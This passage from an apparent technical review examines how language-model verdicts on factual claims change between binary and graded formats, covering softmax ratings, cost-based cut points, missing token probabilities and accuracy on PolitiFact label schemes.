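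A successor won the next contest, FEVER 8, in 2025. Entrants could use only open models, on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory and an average of 60 seconds per claim. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, reused the prompt with Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter model, and scored 0.33 against 0.27 for the runner-up. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 50.4 percent because the organisers had changed the scoring. The software now simply chose the label with the highest rating. Softmax would not have changed that choice, because it preserves the order of the ratings.

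### Is a softmax over ratings a probability?

The four shares in the table are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities, but there are several reasons to doubt that 0.68 means a 68 percent chance that "Refuted" is the right label.

The size of each label's share depends on the formula that converts the ratings. Softmax multiplies a label's odds against the others by 2.718 for every extra point on the scale, a figure with no basis in fact-checking. Halving the ratings before the conversion would lower the share for "Refuted" from 0.68 to 0.49, and dividing each rating by the sum of the four would lower it to 0.38. All three methods rank the labels in the same order.

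The scale also limits how large a share any label can get. If a model rates one label 5 and the other three 1, the first label's share is 148.4 / (148.4 + 3 × 2.7), or 0.95, so the system can never assign a label 99 percent, however strong the evidence. Only 369 different sets of shares are possible.

Softmax depends only on the differences between ratings, so a model that strongly agrees with all four labels and one that strongly disagrees with all four both end up with 0.25 for each label. The scores are the same even if the first model found evidence for every label and the second found none.

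Ullrich and colleagues acknowledged that their probabilities were "only emulated" and that ties could occur, and they planned to look for a better method. They did not report testing whether labels with a share of 0.68 were right about 68 percent of the time. Such a test, with a temperature adjustment if needed, could justify calling the shares probabilities. Until then, the shares are better treated as a way of ranking labels.

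Token probabilities need the same test before anyone uses them as the probability that a claim is true.

### How costs set the cut point

Turning a score into a decision requires a cut point, and the best one depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a newsroom's software either passes a claim or blocks it. Passing a false claim costs 4 units, blocking a true one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, passing it costs 4 × (1 − p) on average and blocking it costs p. Passing is cheaper when

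4 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.8.

Suppose passing a false claim carries a loss of 4 and blocking a true one carries a loss of 1. A claim with a 0.90 probability of being true should pass, because the average loss is 0.40 if it passes and 0.90 if it is blocked. A claim at 0.75 should be blocked, although it is probably true, because the average loss is 1.00 if it passes and 0.75 if it is blocked. In general, the cutoff is the loss from passing a false claim divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 0.80 here.

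Statisticians use the same relation to grade forecasts. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule for a cut point t in which the penalty is t for a false positive and 1 − t for a false negative. With t at 0.8, the penalties are 0.8 and 0.2, again a ratio of 4 to 1.

A printed "True" or "False" also depends on a cut point. Software that picks the more likely of the two words prints "True" whenever P(True) is above 0.5, which is the right rule only if calling a false claim true is as bad as calling a true claim false.

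Many systems can also send a claim to a human reviewer. If review carries a loss of 0.3 and always finds the right answer, it has the lowest expected loss for any p between 0.30 and 0.925, so the claim at 0.90 would go to the reviewer.

All of this assumes that the score is a calibrated probability. If only 70 in 100 of the claims that score 0.90 are true, the average loss is 1.2 for passing one and 0.7 for blocking it. An expected rating is not a probability of truth, so comparing 0.675 with the 0.8 threshold would be a mistake. The newsroom can correct for this by collecting claims with known verdicts and counting how many are true at each rating. If 70 percent of the claims rated 4 and 92 percent of those rated 5 turned out true, it should pass only the 5s. Finding out which format needs the least correction requires calibration experiments.

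Calibration is unnecessary when the number of checks is fixed. If a team can review 50 verdicts out of 1,000, it should check the 50 with the lowest confidence, and any score that ranks the verdicts in the same order picks the same 50. Gulati and Wunder studied this case with three open models that judged their own solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the probability of "yes" with a probe trained on labelled solutions to read the model's internal activity. When reviewers checked 5 percent of the solutions, they caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors with the probe than with the probability of "yes", with a median of 7.4. This suggests that even the token probability leaves out some of what the model has computed. The probe did worse on problem sets it had not been trained on, so it would need new labelled examples for each kind of claim.

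### When the provider withholds token probabilities

P(True) and the expected rating both need token probabilities, which many of the strongest commercial models do not supply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning. Some of the smaller GPT-6 models allow this, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude ignores requests for token probabilities. It also returns only one answer per request, so each repeated run needs its own request. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

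Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so some ratings may be missing. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used the top 20 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave any missing rating a probability of 0.00001. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) used the top 5 and gave missing scores a probability of zero. The effect is usually small. A token outside the top 20 can have a probability of at most 1/21, or about 5 percent, but the limit for a token outside the top 5 is 1/6, or about 17 percent, which is enough to shift an expected rating noticeably.

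Plaud and colleagues describe a way to apply a cut point t without seeing any probabilities. Some services let users adjust a token's score before the software picks a token. Lowering the score of "True" by ln(t / (1 − t)) makes the model print "True" only if P(True) is at least t. For a cut point of 0.8, the reduction is ln 4, or about 1.39. The method requires the software to restrict the model to "True" and "False" and always pick the one with the higher adjusted score.

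One such request shows only which side of the cut point a claim is on, which is all the newsroom needs. Each further request with a different cut point can halve the remaining range for the probability, so five requests would place it within about 0.03. Anthropic's compatibility service also ignores this setting.

| Method | What the service must provide | Requests per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Text | 1 |
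| P(True) | Probabilities of the tokens for both options | 1 |
| Expected rating | Probabilities of all points on the scale | 1 |
| Share of repeated runs | Text, with tokens chosen at random | Often 10 or more |
| Rating for every label | Text | 1 |
| Adjusted token score | Control over token scores | 1 per cut point |

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, a team can approximate its expected ratings by averaging repeated runs, which costs more. The team can also run an open model on its own computers, as Narayanan did, and read every probability directly.

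## Does a model's judgement change when it gets many options instead of two?

Counting ratings of 4 and 5 as "true" assumes that the model would also have called those claims true if given only two labels. Researchers have tested this by giving the same models the same items in both formats, and the answers often disagree. Which format produces more "true" judgements varies with the task, the wording of the options and how middling ratings are counted.

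### The same opinions on a scale and with two labels

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 210 statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and "Thanksgiving should be moved to a different date". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and large versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt described a survey respondent by details such as age, education and political views, and told the model to answer as that person would. A model usually answered each statement for about 30 of these profiles, which stayed the same when the answer format changed.

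In the graded format, the model gave a number from 0 ("completely oppose") to 10 ("completely support"). In the binary formats, it answered "Yes" or "No", or answered 1 or 0, where 1 meant support in one version and opposition in the other. To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as support and ratings below 5 as opposition, and assigned each 5 to a side at random.

Opinions have no correct answer, so a second experiment used 213 news headlines that eight people had already rated for how positive they were. The models, again acting as survey respondents, rated each headline from 1 ("very negative") to 6 ("very positive") or put it in one of two classes. The basic binary version used the letters K and L, with K meaning positive in half the trials and L in the other half, so that any bias toward one letter would cancel out. Two more versions used the questions "Is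 this headline positive?" and "Is this headline negative?"

| Items | Format | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 0 to 10 | 74.5% support |
| Opinions | "Yes" means support | 60.7% support |
| Opinions | 1 means support | 65.7% support |
| Opinions | 0 means support | 58.7% support |
| Headlines | 1 to 6 | 39.9% positive |
| Headlines | K or L | 24.6% positive |
| Headlines | "Yes" means positive | 23.2% positive |
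| Headlines | "No" means positive | 59.3% positive |

The figures are averages over the five models. Every binary format produced less support for the opinions than the scale did. With most binary formats, the models also judged fewer headlines positive, but they judged more headlines positive when "No" meant positive. They answered "No" to "Is this headline positive?" 77 percent of the time and "No" to "Is this headline negative?" 59 percent of the time. They must therefore have answered "No" to both questions about the same headline in at least 36 percent of cases.

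### A shifted cut point or a liking for "No"?

Either of two biases could produce these results. A model might need a higher underlying score before it gives a favourable verdict (a shifted cut point), so it would lean towards the unfavourable verdict whatever the labels were. Or it might favour the word "No", so it would lean towards whichever verdict "No" stood for.

The results for opinions suggest that the cut point shifted. The two versions with digits, neither of which used the word "No", averaged 62.2 percent support, still 12 percentage points below support on the scale.

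For the headlines, Lu and colleagues separated the two habits with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In simplified form:

log-odds of "positive" = β × H + a + b × Q + c × W

H is the human rating of the headline, and β measures how strongly the model's verdict follows that rating. Q is 1 for yes-or-no questions and 0 when the answers are K and L. W is +1 if "Yes" means positive, −1 if "No" does, and 0 for K and L. A negative *a* means that the model's cut point is shifted, so it leans towards "negative" even with neutral letters. A negative *c* means that the model favours "No" whether "No" means positive or negative. The estimates were −0.885 for *a*, 1.153 for *b* and −1.320 for *c*. For a headline that people rated as exactly neutral, these estimates imply the following.

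| Labels | Sum of the terms | Chance of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| K or L | −0.885 | 29% |
| "Yes" means positive | −0.885 + 1.153 − 1.320 = −1.05 | 26% |
| "No" means positive | −0.885 + 1.153 + 1.320 = 1.59 | 83% |

(Lu and colleagues describe the opposite coding of Q, but the comparisons they report fit only this one.) Both habits appear, though the evidence for the shifted cut point is weaker because the 95 percent interval for *a*, −1.735 to −0.023, almost reaches zero. The interval for *c* is −2.160 to −0.465. In a similar regression on the opinions, a statement that a model rated 5 on average has a predicted chance of support of about 27 percent in a binary format. The choice of digits or words had no clear effect in that regression.

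The experiment on headlines can't distinguish a model that favours the word "No" from one that tends to reject whatever a question proposes. To change the meaning of "No", the researchers also had to change the question from "Is this headline positive?" to "Is this headline negative?"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested how question wording affects the answers of five models classifying legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, models chose the second option, equivalent to "no", between 31 and 203 percent more often when asked questions like "Is this clause valid?" than when asked the neutral question, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concluded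 that, in English, the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

The counts suggest instead that all five models moved away from the option that the question put forward, even when rejecting it required a "Yes". GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 English items when the question was neutral. A "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" also means that the clause is valid, so a model that favoured "No" should have given more than 2,129 such answers. GPT-4o gave 1,476. Braun counted this as an increase by comparing it with the 1,265 neutral answers for the second option, but that option corresponds to "Yes" in this version. The other four models also gave fewer "No" answers than their neutral choices implied. Some of this movement may come from the neutral question, where models may have chosen the first option more often because of its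 position.

### How much weight the opinion study can bear

Midpoint ratings are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop from 74.5 to 60.7 percent in the experiment with opinions. Ratings of 5 were randomly split between support and opposition, so even if every 5 became a "No" when the model had to choose, only the half counted as support would add to the drop. About 28 percent of all ratings would have to be 5s to explain the whole drop. The headline ratings fell by a similar amount, and their scale from 1 to 6 has no midpoint.

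The decision to divide the scale at 5 matters more. A respondent who rates a proposal 6 out of 10 may consistently say "No" when asked to support it. The results show that the models switch from "No" to "Yes" somewhere above 5, not that their opinions change with the format. Counting only ratings of 7 and above as support would have narrowed the gap and might have closed it.

The scale did better on the headlines, where the models' answers can be compared with human ratings. The models' ratings on the scale had no clear overall lean, while their verdicts with K and L were too negative.

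The study has other limits as evidence about how models judge claims. All five models date from 2024. Each was guessing what a particular person would say, and a model may answer differently when speaking for itself. "Thanksgiving should be moved" also expresses a preference, so a rating of 6 can't be too high in the way it can for a false claim.

People seem to lean the other way. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13 percent more likely to answer "Yes" in a binary format than on a continuous scale. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already tested nine older models for acquiescence and four other human habits, and no model matched people on all five. The models' answers also shifted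 when the researchers added typing errors that don't affect people. Some difference between any two prompts is therefore normal, but random sensitivity would not explain why five models shifted in the same direction on the opinions.

### Factual questions the model cannot answer

Factual questions are closer to claims. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, worked out whether each of four models knew the answer to each question, believed a wrong answer, or had no relevant knowledge. They then put each one to the models both as a yes-or-no question, such as "Do restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country of origin?", and as a choice between two full statements, one denying the other. The content was the same, but the second version let the model reject a statement without writing "No".

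Song and colleagues measured a model's bias towards "no" as its accuracy when the right answer was "no" minus its accuracy when the right answer was "yes", and compared this bias across the two versions. When the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the bias was stronger in the yes-or-no version for 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. The bias was weaker when the model knew the answer or held a false belief. Supplying a relevant text reduced it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased it.

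A model can therefore label a claim "false" because it doesn't know the answer. For example, it could correctly reject the claim that Bissau is in Congo without knowing where Bissau is. Letting the model say that it can't answer helps. On questions where GPT-4o lacked knowledge and the right answer was "yes", it changed 62 percent of its "No" answers to "Unanswerable" when given that option, compared with 34 percent of its "Yes" answers. But on questions that Qwen2.5 did know, it also changed 60 percent of its correct "No" answers to "Unanswerable".

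Song and colleagues' result explains why two options can pull verdicts towards "false". They did not test a graded scale, so the result does not show what ratings their models would have given from 1 to 5. Three of their four models were also small.

### Verdicts on an agent's work

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They studied AI agents, which are models that operate software to carry out tasks such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. Other models used the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 attempts to judge whether each had succeeded. The reference verdicts came from scripts that checked the final result. According to these scripts, 47 percent of the attempts on websites and 22 percent of those on desktop software succeeded.

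The standard prompt had three options, "success", "partial success" and "failure", and the researchers counted partial success as failure. Removing the middle option made Gemini 2.5 Flash more lenient on the website tasks. It still recognised 90 percent of the successes, but the share of failures it caught fell from 47 to 36 percent. On the desktop tasks, that share fell only from 63 to 61 percent.

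Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including scores from 1 to 10, lettered options and lists of true-or-false statements. With two options, the models marked 72 percent of attempts as successes, whereas the scripts would have marked 57 percent. Adding a third option reduced the excess somewhat, but scales with more than three points did not help meaningfully more. Some templates described a middle answer as "uncertain", but the models gave such answers only 1 or 2 percent of the time, even in ambiguous cases. On one scale from 1 to 10, about three quarters of the scores were at the very top.

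Changing the procedure helped more than any change of scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71 percent of the failures on the website tasks when it wrote down how such a task is normally done before judging the attempt. Stronger models were also less lenient even without this step. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 caught 78 percent of failures across both sets of tasks, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

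### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each team counted middling verdicts. Lu and colleagues treated any rating above 5 as favourable, including lukewarm ones, while Andrade and colleagues treated partial success as unfavourable. Averaged over Andrade and colleagues' templates, 70 percent of verdicts were full successes and 6 percent were partial ones. If partial success had counted as favourable, the total would have been 76 percent, compared with 72 percent for two options, and the binary format would have looked slightly harsher than the format with more options instead of more lenient. The comparison is rough because the average covers many kinds of template, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the counting rule. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the choice of rule for converting verdicts of 0.5 also changed how the judges ranked.

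The definitions of the options matter too. In the agent study, "failure" meant that the assistant had taken "mostly incorrect" steps, and the researchers kept that definition when they removed "partial success". An attempt that missed one step out of ten then fitted neither label, but it was closer to "success". Defining failure as "anything less than complete" would probably have moved such attempts towards "failure". For claims, the equivalent choice is whether "false" means "mostly wrong" or "not entirely right".

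The material being judged also differed. Song and colleagues found that a model without knowledge of a subject tends to answer "No". The models judging agents had plenty of evidence, and most of it looked like competent work. Andrade and colleagues describe cases in which a model wrote an argument to justify a flawed attempt. A fact-checking system that searches for evidence might lean towards "No" if the search finds nothing, or towards "Yes" if it finds a plausible page that doesn't quite support the claim.

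All of this is compatible with a model forming one judgement and applying different cut points in different formats. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such a shared judgement inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3, for example, rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which components influenced the answer and found a set that was active in both formats, followed by others that turned the result into a digit or a word.

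Feldhus and colleagues then copied the activity of the shared components from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally lead to "No". In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, this changed the answer to the positive label in at least 99 percent of cases on four of five tasks. It often failed in other models. The largest Gemma 3 model changed its answer in 97 percent of cases on one task but in 5 percent or fewer on the other four. The failures could mean that the last step blocks the signal, as Feldhus and colleagues believe, or that part of the judgement itself depends on the format.

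Verdicts can also match when the underlying judgements differ. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) applies the cut-point model to pass-or-fail verdicts, which stay the same if the underlying scores move without crossing the cut point. Cole constructed 14 such shifts in a judge's scores for answers to mathematics and science problems. None was visible in the pass-or-fail verdicts, but all 14 were visible with three grades. This fits the finding that a third option helps, though Cole's shifts were artificial.

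### Factual claims and the models of 2026

No published experiment appears to have asked 2026 models to judge the same factual claims both as true or false and on a graded scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the closest recent work. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity on several scales, and separately labelled 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Because the ratings and labels covered different items, the experiment can't show whether a model's judgement changes between formats.

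The study shows that recent models still don't consistently lean toward accepting or rejecting answers when they give binary verdicts. When the prompt included the correct answer, the models labelled 96.5 percent of the answers correctly. With a short prompt, 81 percent of the errors were acceptances of wrong answers. With a long prompt containing detailed instructions and examples, that share fell to 52 percent. On the 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may have contributed.

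These models had the right answer to compare against, which a person checking a claim usually doesn't. A direct test would need claims that experts have already graded for their degree of truth. It would present each claim both as stated and in negated form, to distinguish a tendency to answer "false" from a tendency to reject the proposed option. It would also need to compare the ratings with the labels at several cut points, since a single cut in the middle of the scale can create a disagreement or hide one. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) has a suitable scale, with seven worded points from "definitely false" through "uncertain" to "definitely true".

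## How accurate are binary and graded verdicts in fact-checking?

Fact-checkers have published thousands of graded verdicts, so researchers can count how often a model reaches the same verdict. Models agree with the fact-checkers far more often when researchers merge the labels into two than when they keep five or six. Some of that difference comes from the models, and some from how researchers count accuracy.

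### Why raw accuracy cannot compare formats

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference exactly. If all labels are equally common, random guessing scores 50 percent with two labels and 20 percent with five. A score of 50 percent is therefore worthless in the first format and respectable in the second. One remedy is to calculate how far a model gets from guessing towards perfection:

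(accuracy − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

By this measure, 60 percent with two labels and 36 percent with five are equally good, because both give 0.2.

Labels are rarely equally common, which raises the accuracy a program can reach by always giving the most common one. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses 2,035 scientific claims, of which 50.4 percent have the label "Not Enough Evidence". A program that always gives that answer has an accuracy of 50.4 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.22. A label's F1 score combines the share of claims given that label that deserved it with the share of claims deserving it that received it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels equally, so ignoring the rarer labels lowers it considerably. The two measures can rank models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher accuracy than Qwen3 8B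 (81.1 against 80.8 percent) but a much lower macro-F1 (0.72 against 0.79).

Neither measure accounts for near misses. If PolitiFact rated a claim True, both measures count "mostly true" as no better an answer than "false". Suppose experts rated five claims 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a five-point truth scale. Model A rated them 4, 5, 4, 1 and 2, while model B rated them 5, 1, 3, 5 and 1. The last column shows a judge that answers 3 every time.

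| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Dichotomised accuracy (3 or more counts as true) | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Average distance in points | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share within one point | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Model A never gives the exact rating, but it is always close and always on the correct side of the cut. Model B gives the exact rating three times and is far off twice. Only dichotomised accuracy allows a fair comparison with a model that answered "true" or "false", because both are then scored on the same two labels and would get the same expected score by guessing. However, dichotomised accuracy depends on the cut. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as true, model A drops to 80 percent.

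The share of ratings within one point of the reference is a lenient measure, since always answering 3 scores 60 percent when the five labels are equally common. It can also hide differences in average error. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, GPT-5 came within one point of the reference in 92 percent of cases and the best specially trained model in 91 percent, although GPT-5's average error was substantially larger.

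### The same claims with two, three and five labels

Sahitaj and colleagues compared label schemes on 17,856 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and January 2024. They left out claims not attributed to a named public figure, such as social media posts, because PolitiFact rated most of those false. For the three-label scheme, they merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False. For the binary scheme, they also counted Half True as mostly true.

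The researchers ran each model three times on every claim and took the majority verdict. In half of the tests, the prompt included the top ten results of a web search, from which they had removed fact-checking sites and snippets with words such as "debunk". The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the search results. The first two rows show strategies that require no judgement.

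| Judge | Two labels | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing in proportion to each label's frequency | 50.1 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Always the commonest label | 52.7 | 47.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 50.4 / 55.7 | 46.4 / 49.8 | 27.3 / 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.3 / 58.9 | 47.2 / 52.5 | 29.3 / 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 68.4 / 69.1 | 54.2 / 55.6 | 35.6 / 38.9 |
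| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 70.7 / 73.4 | 55.6 / 58.9 | 35.7 / 40.5 |

Every model's accuracy fell each time labels were added. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains only part of the drop. With evidence, Llama 3.3 closed 47 percent of the gap between proportional guessing and perfect accuracy with two labels, 35 percent with three and 24 percent with five. With three labels and no evidence, the two small models did no better than always choosing the most common label.

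The two-label figures need some caution. Sahitaj and colleagues report both accuracy and micro-F1, which should be equal when every claim gets exactly one label. The two match for three and five labels, but for two labels micro-F1 is higher, by 12 points for the smallest model without evidence and by about 1 point for Llama 3.3 with evidence. The researchers don't explain the difference.

Sahitaj and colleagues' scores treat every wrong label alike, so the five-label column does not show how many errors were near misses. The models answered a separate prompt for each scheme. Merging their five-label verdicts into two afterwards would have shown whether models judge better when asked for two labels or whether the two-label test is just easier. One result does favour finer labels, in that the quality of the written explanations, as graded by another model, TIGERScore, did not differ measurably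 between the schemes.

How researchers classify Half True affects the two-label scores as well. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts from several fact-checking organisations and counted mixtures of true and false as false. If Sahitaj and colleagues had done the same, a program that always answered "false" would have been 67 percent accurate, close to their best model's 73.4 percent. Binary accuracy on PolitiFact claims is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they classified Half True.

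### A truth score from 0 to 100

Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) tested a much finer scale earlier, in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*. Their dataset was LIAR, a collection of nearly 13,000 short political statements with PolitiFact's six labels. They asked a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to analyse each statement and then score it from 0 ("definitively false") to 100 ("definitively true"). They compared this prompt with one that listed PolitiFact's definitions and another that offered "correct", "incorrect" and "somewhat true/somewhat false".

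| Prompt | Accuracy with two labels | Accuracy with six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 66.98% | 28.58% |
| PolitiFact's six labels | 65.50% | 26.64% |
| Three options | 40% | Not applicable |

For the two-label results, Rivera and colleagues split PolitiFact's six-label scale in the middle. On this split, the six-label prompt did almost as well as the prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 100, so its weaker results on the full scale came mostly from confusing neighbouring labels.

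The researchers divided the 0–100 score range into six equal bands of about 17 points, one for each PolitiFact label. The bands fit the labels badly because False and Pants on Fire differ only in how ridiculous the claim is, which a truth score cannot capture. A model that is sure a claim is false should score it near 0, which falls in the Pants on Fire band. To match a rating of False, it would have to give a score between 17 and 33, as if the claim were partly true or the verdict in some doubt.

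Rivera and colleagues included the six-label prompt partly because PolitiFact's definitions call for uneven bands. That prompt did no better, so the bands cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggested that the six labels "may be too subjective" and used two labels in the rest of their experiments.

That is plausible, but the test can't show whether the errors come from subjective labels or from the model's lack of facts. GPT-4 had no evidence to work with, and a third of its verdicts were wrong even with two labels. Comparing the verdicts of two independent teams of fact-checkers on the same claims would show how accurate a model could be when scored against such labels.

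A test in *Fact-check?* (2026) suggests that middle categories cause much of the disagreement between judges. Two people and Claude sorted 100 replies by the chatbot Grok by whether Grok's verdict was true, false, mixed or missing. Claude agreed with each person on 74 replies. Of the 26 disagreements in each comparison, two or three were between true and false, and the rest involved a mixed or missing verdict. The judges only had to identify Grok's verdict, which should be easier than judging the claims themselves.

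The 40 percent for the three-option prompt is hard to interpret because Rivera and colleagues list it as binary accuracy without explaining how they counted "somewhat true/somewhat false". If they always counted that answer as wrong, even a careful judge would lose points for every claim it placed in the middle. The prompt also scored 0.375 on a measure of how well it separates true claims from false ones, where random guessing gets 0.5. The same model did much better with the other prompts, so the low scores are more likely due to the conversion to two labels than to the model's judgement.

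### Have stronger models closed the gap?

Stronger models have raised accuracy on graded labels, but published tests still show a large gap between graded and two-label accuracy. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* has the broadest test, with 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 and 6,137 PolitiFact claims. Given only the claim and its speaker, GPT-4o matched the six-label verdict 27 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 31 percent and OpenAI's o1 42 percent. The study did not test two labels, but it cites earlier work in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70 percent on PolitiFact claims with two labels.

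A version of GPT-4o that could search the web scored 77 percent on the six labels, but 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. It may have looked up many of its verdicts. That is useful to someone checking an old claim, but it makes the score weak evidence of how well the model would judge new ones.

When the researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, accuracy rose to between 77 and 92 percent for all but the smallest models. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the test mainly measured whether a model could find and copy the right label. Even then, the best model identified only 64 percent of Pants on Fire claims, compared with at least 93 percent for every other label.

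Fine-grained verdicts remain difficult when the evidence is raw data. Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics*, tested claims that PolitiFact had checked against congressional voting records or statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. With five possible verdicts and no data, GPT-4o was right on 4 percent of 79 voting claims and 7 percent of 68 statistical claims. A system that searched the databases was right on 21 percent of the voting claims and 43 percent of the statistical claims for which it found relevant data.

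These samples are small, but 4 percent is far below the 20 percent that random guessing would give if the labels were equally common, which suggests a systematic error. Devasier and colleagues noticed that the predictions leaned towards "false" and proposed that this happens because one contradictory fact is enough to refute a claim, while confirming it requires support for every part. They give the example "Japan has the 2nd highest life expectancy". Their data put Japan first, so the claim is wrong as worded, but they argue that a good judge should call it true or mostly true.

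In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, against coarser labels by having it score how misleading PolitiFact claims were, from 0 to 1. False claims averaged 0.914 and true ones 0.727, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have labelled a typical true claim misleading. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.86, where the model correctly labelled 92 percent of the false and mostly false claims but only 52 percent of the true and mostly true ones.

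The smaller model's overall accuracy works out to about 89 percent. Always answering "misleading" would have scored 91 percent, because 1,958 of the 2,159 claims were false or mostly false. The larger GPT-5.4 separated the two ends of the scale better.

Some errors by recent models come from caution. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake news detection, includes an "ambiguous" option. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 83.2 percent of 1,390 fake items from November 2025, withheld a clear verdict on 16.6 percent and called only 0.2 percent real. Its accuracy on these items was 83 percent if withholding a verdict counts as an error, and nearly 100 percent if it doesn't. These figures cover only fake items, so they don't show how often the model doubted true ones.

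The best six-label score without search, 42 percent, came from a December 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. Nobody appears to have compared the two formats directly on current models, so it is unknown how much of the gap between them remains. A direct test should use claims that fact-checkers rated after the models' training ended. Alongside exact matches, it should report accuracy after the labels are reduced to true or false, and the average distance between the models' ratings and the fact-checkers'.

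### Splitting the claim into parts

A fact-checker can also split a claim into smaller claims, give each a binary verdict and report the share that is true, instead of grading the whole claim. FActScore, one of the systems Fontana and colleagues describe, uses Wikipedia to score a model's answers this way.

Suppose a leaflet makes ten statements about a mayor, and seven are true. A single true-or-false verdict on the leaflet would be "false". Checking each statement separately gives the share that are true, 0.7, which corresponds to 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8 on a five-point scale. It also shows which three statements need correcting, which a single rating of 4 would not.

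The judge's mistakes also change the share only slightly. If a model judges each part correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the part is true or false, the leaflet's average share will be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 instead of 0.7. Mistakes affect an all-or-nothing rule more. If all ten statements were true and the errors were independent, the model would confirm all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

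*GauntletScore* (2026) describes another way to combine the parts. The system has more than one independent judge assess each part, then weighs their answers with a fixed formula that starts from even odds and limits how far any one answer can move the result. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against a document, the system matched the best published checkers.

Scoring a text by its share of true statements gives every statement equal weight. If the leaflet's seven true statements cover the mayor's education and career, and one of its three false ones says he went to prison for fraud, 0.7 is far too high. Giving the fraud statement a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1 each lowers the score to 7/18, or 0.39. But someone has to choose the weights, which brings back the subjectivity that splitting the text into statements was meant to avoid.

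The score also depends on how finely the software splits the claim. "Canberra is the capital and largest city of Australia" scores 1 out of 2 if the parts are "capital" and "largest city". If the software adds "Canberra is a city" and "Canberra is in Australia", the same claim scores 3 out of 4.

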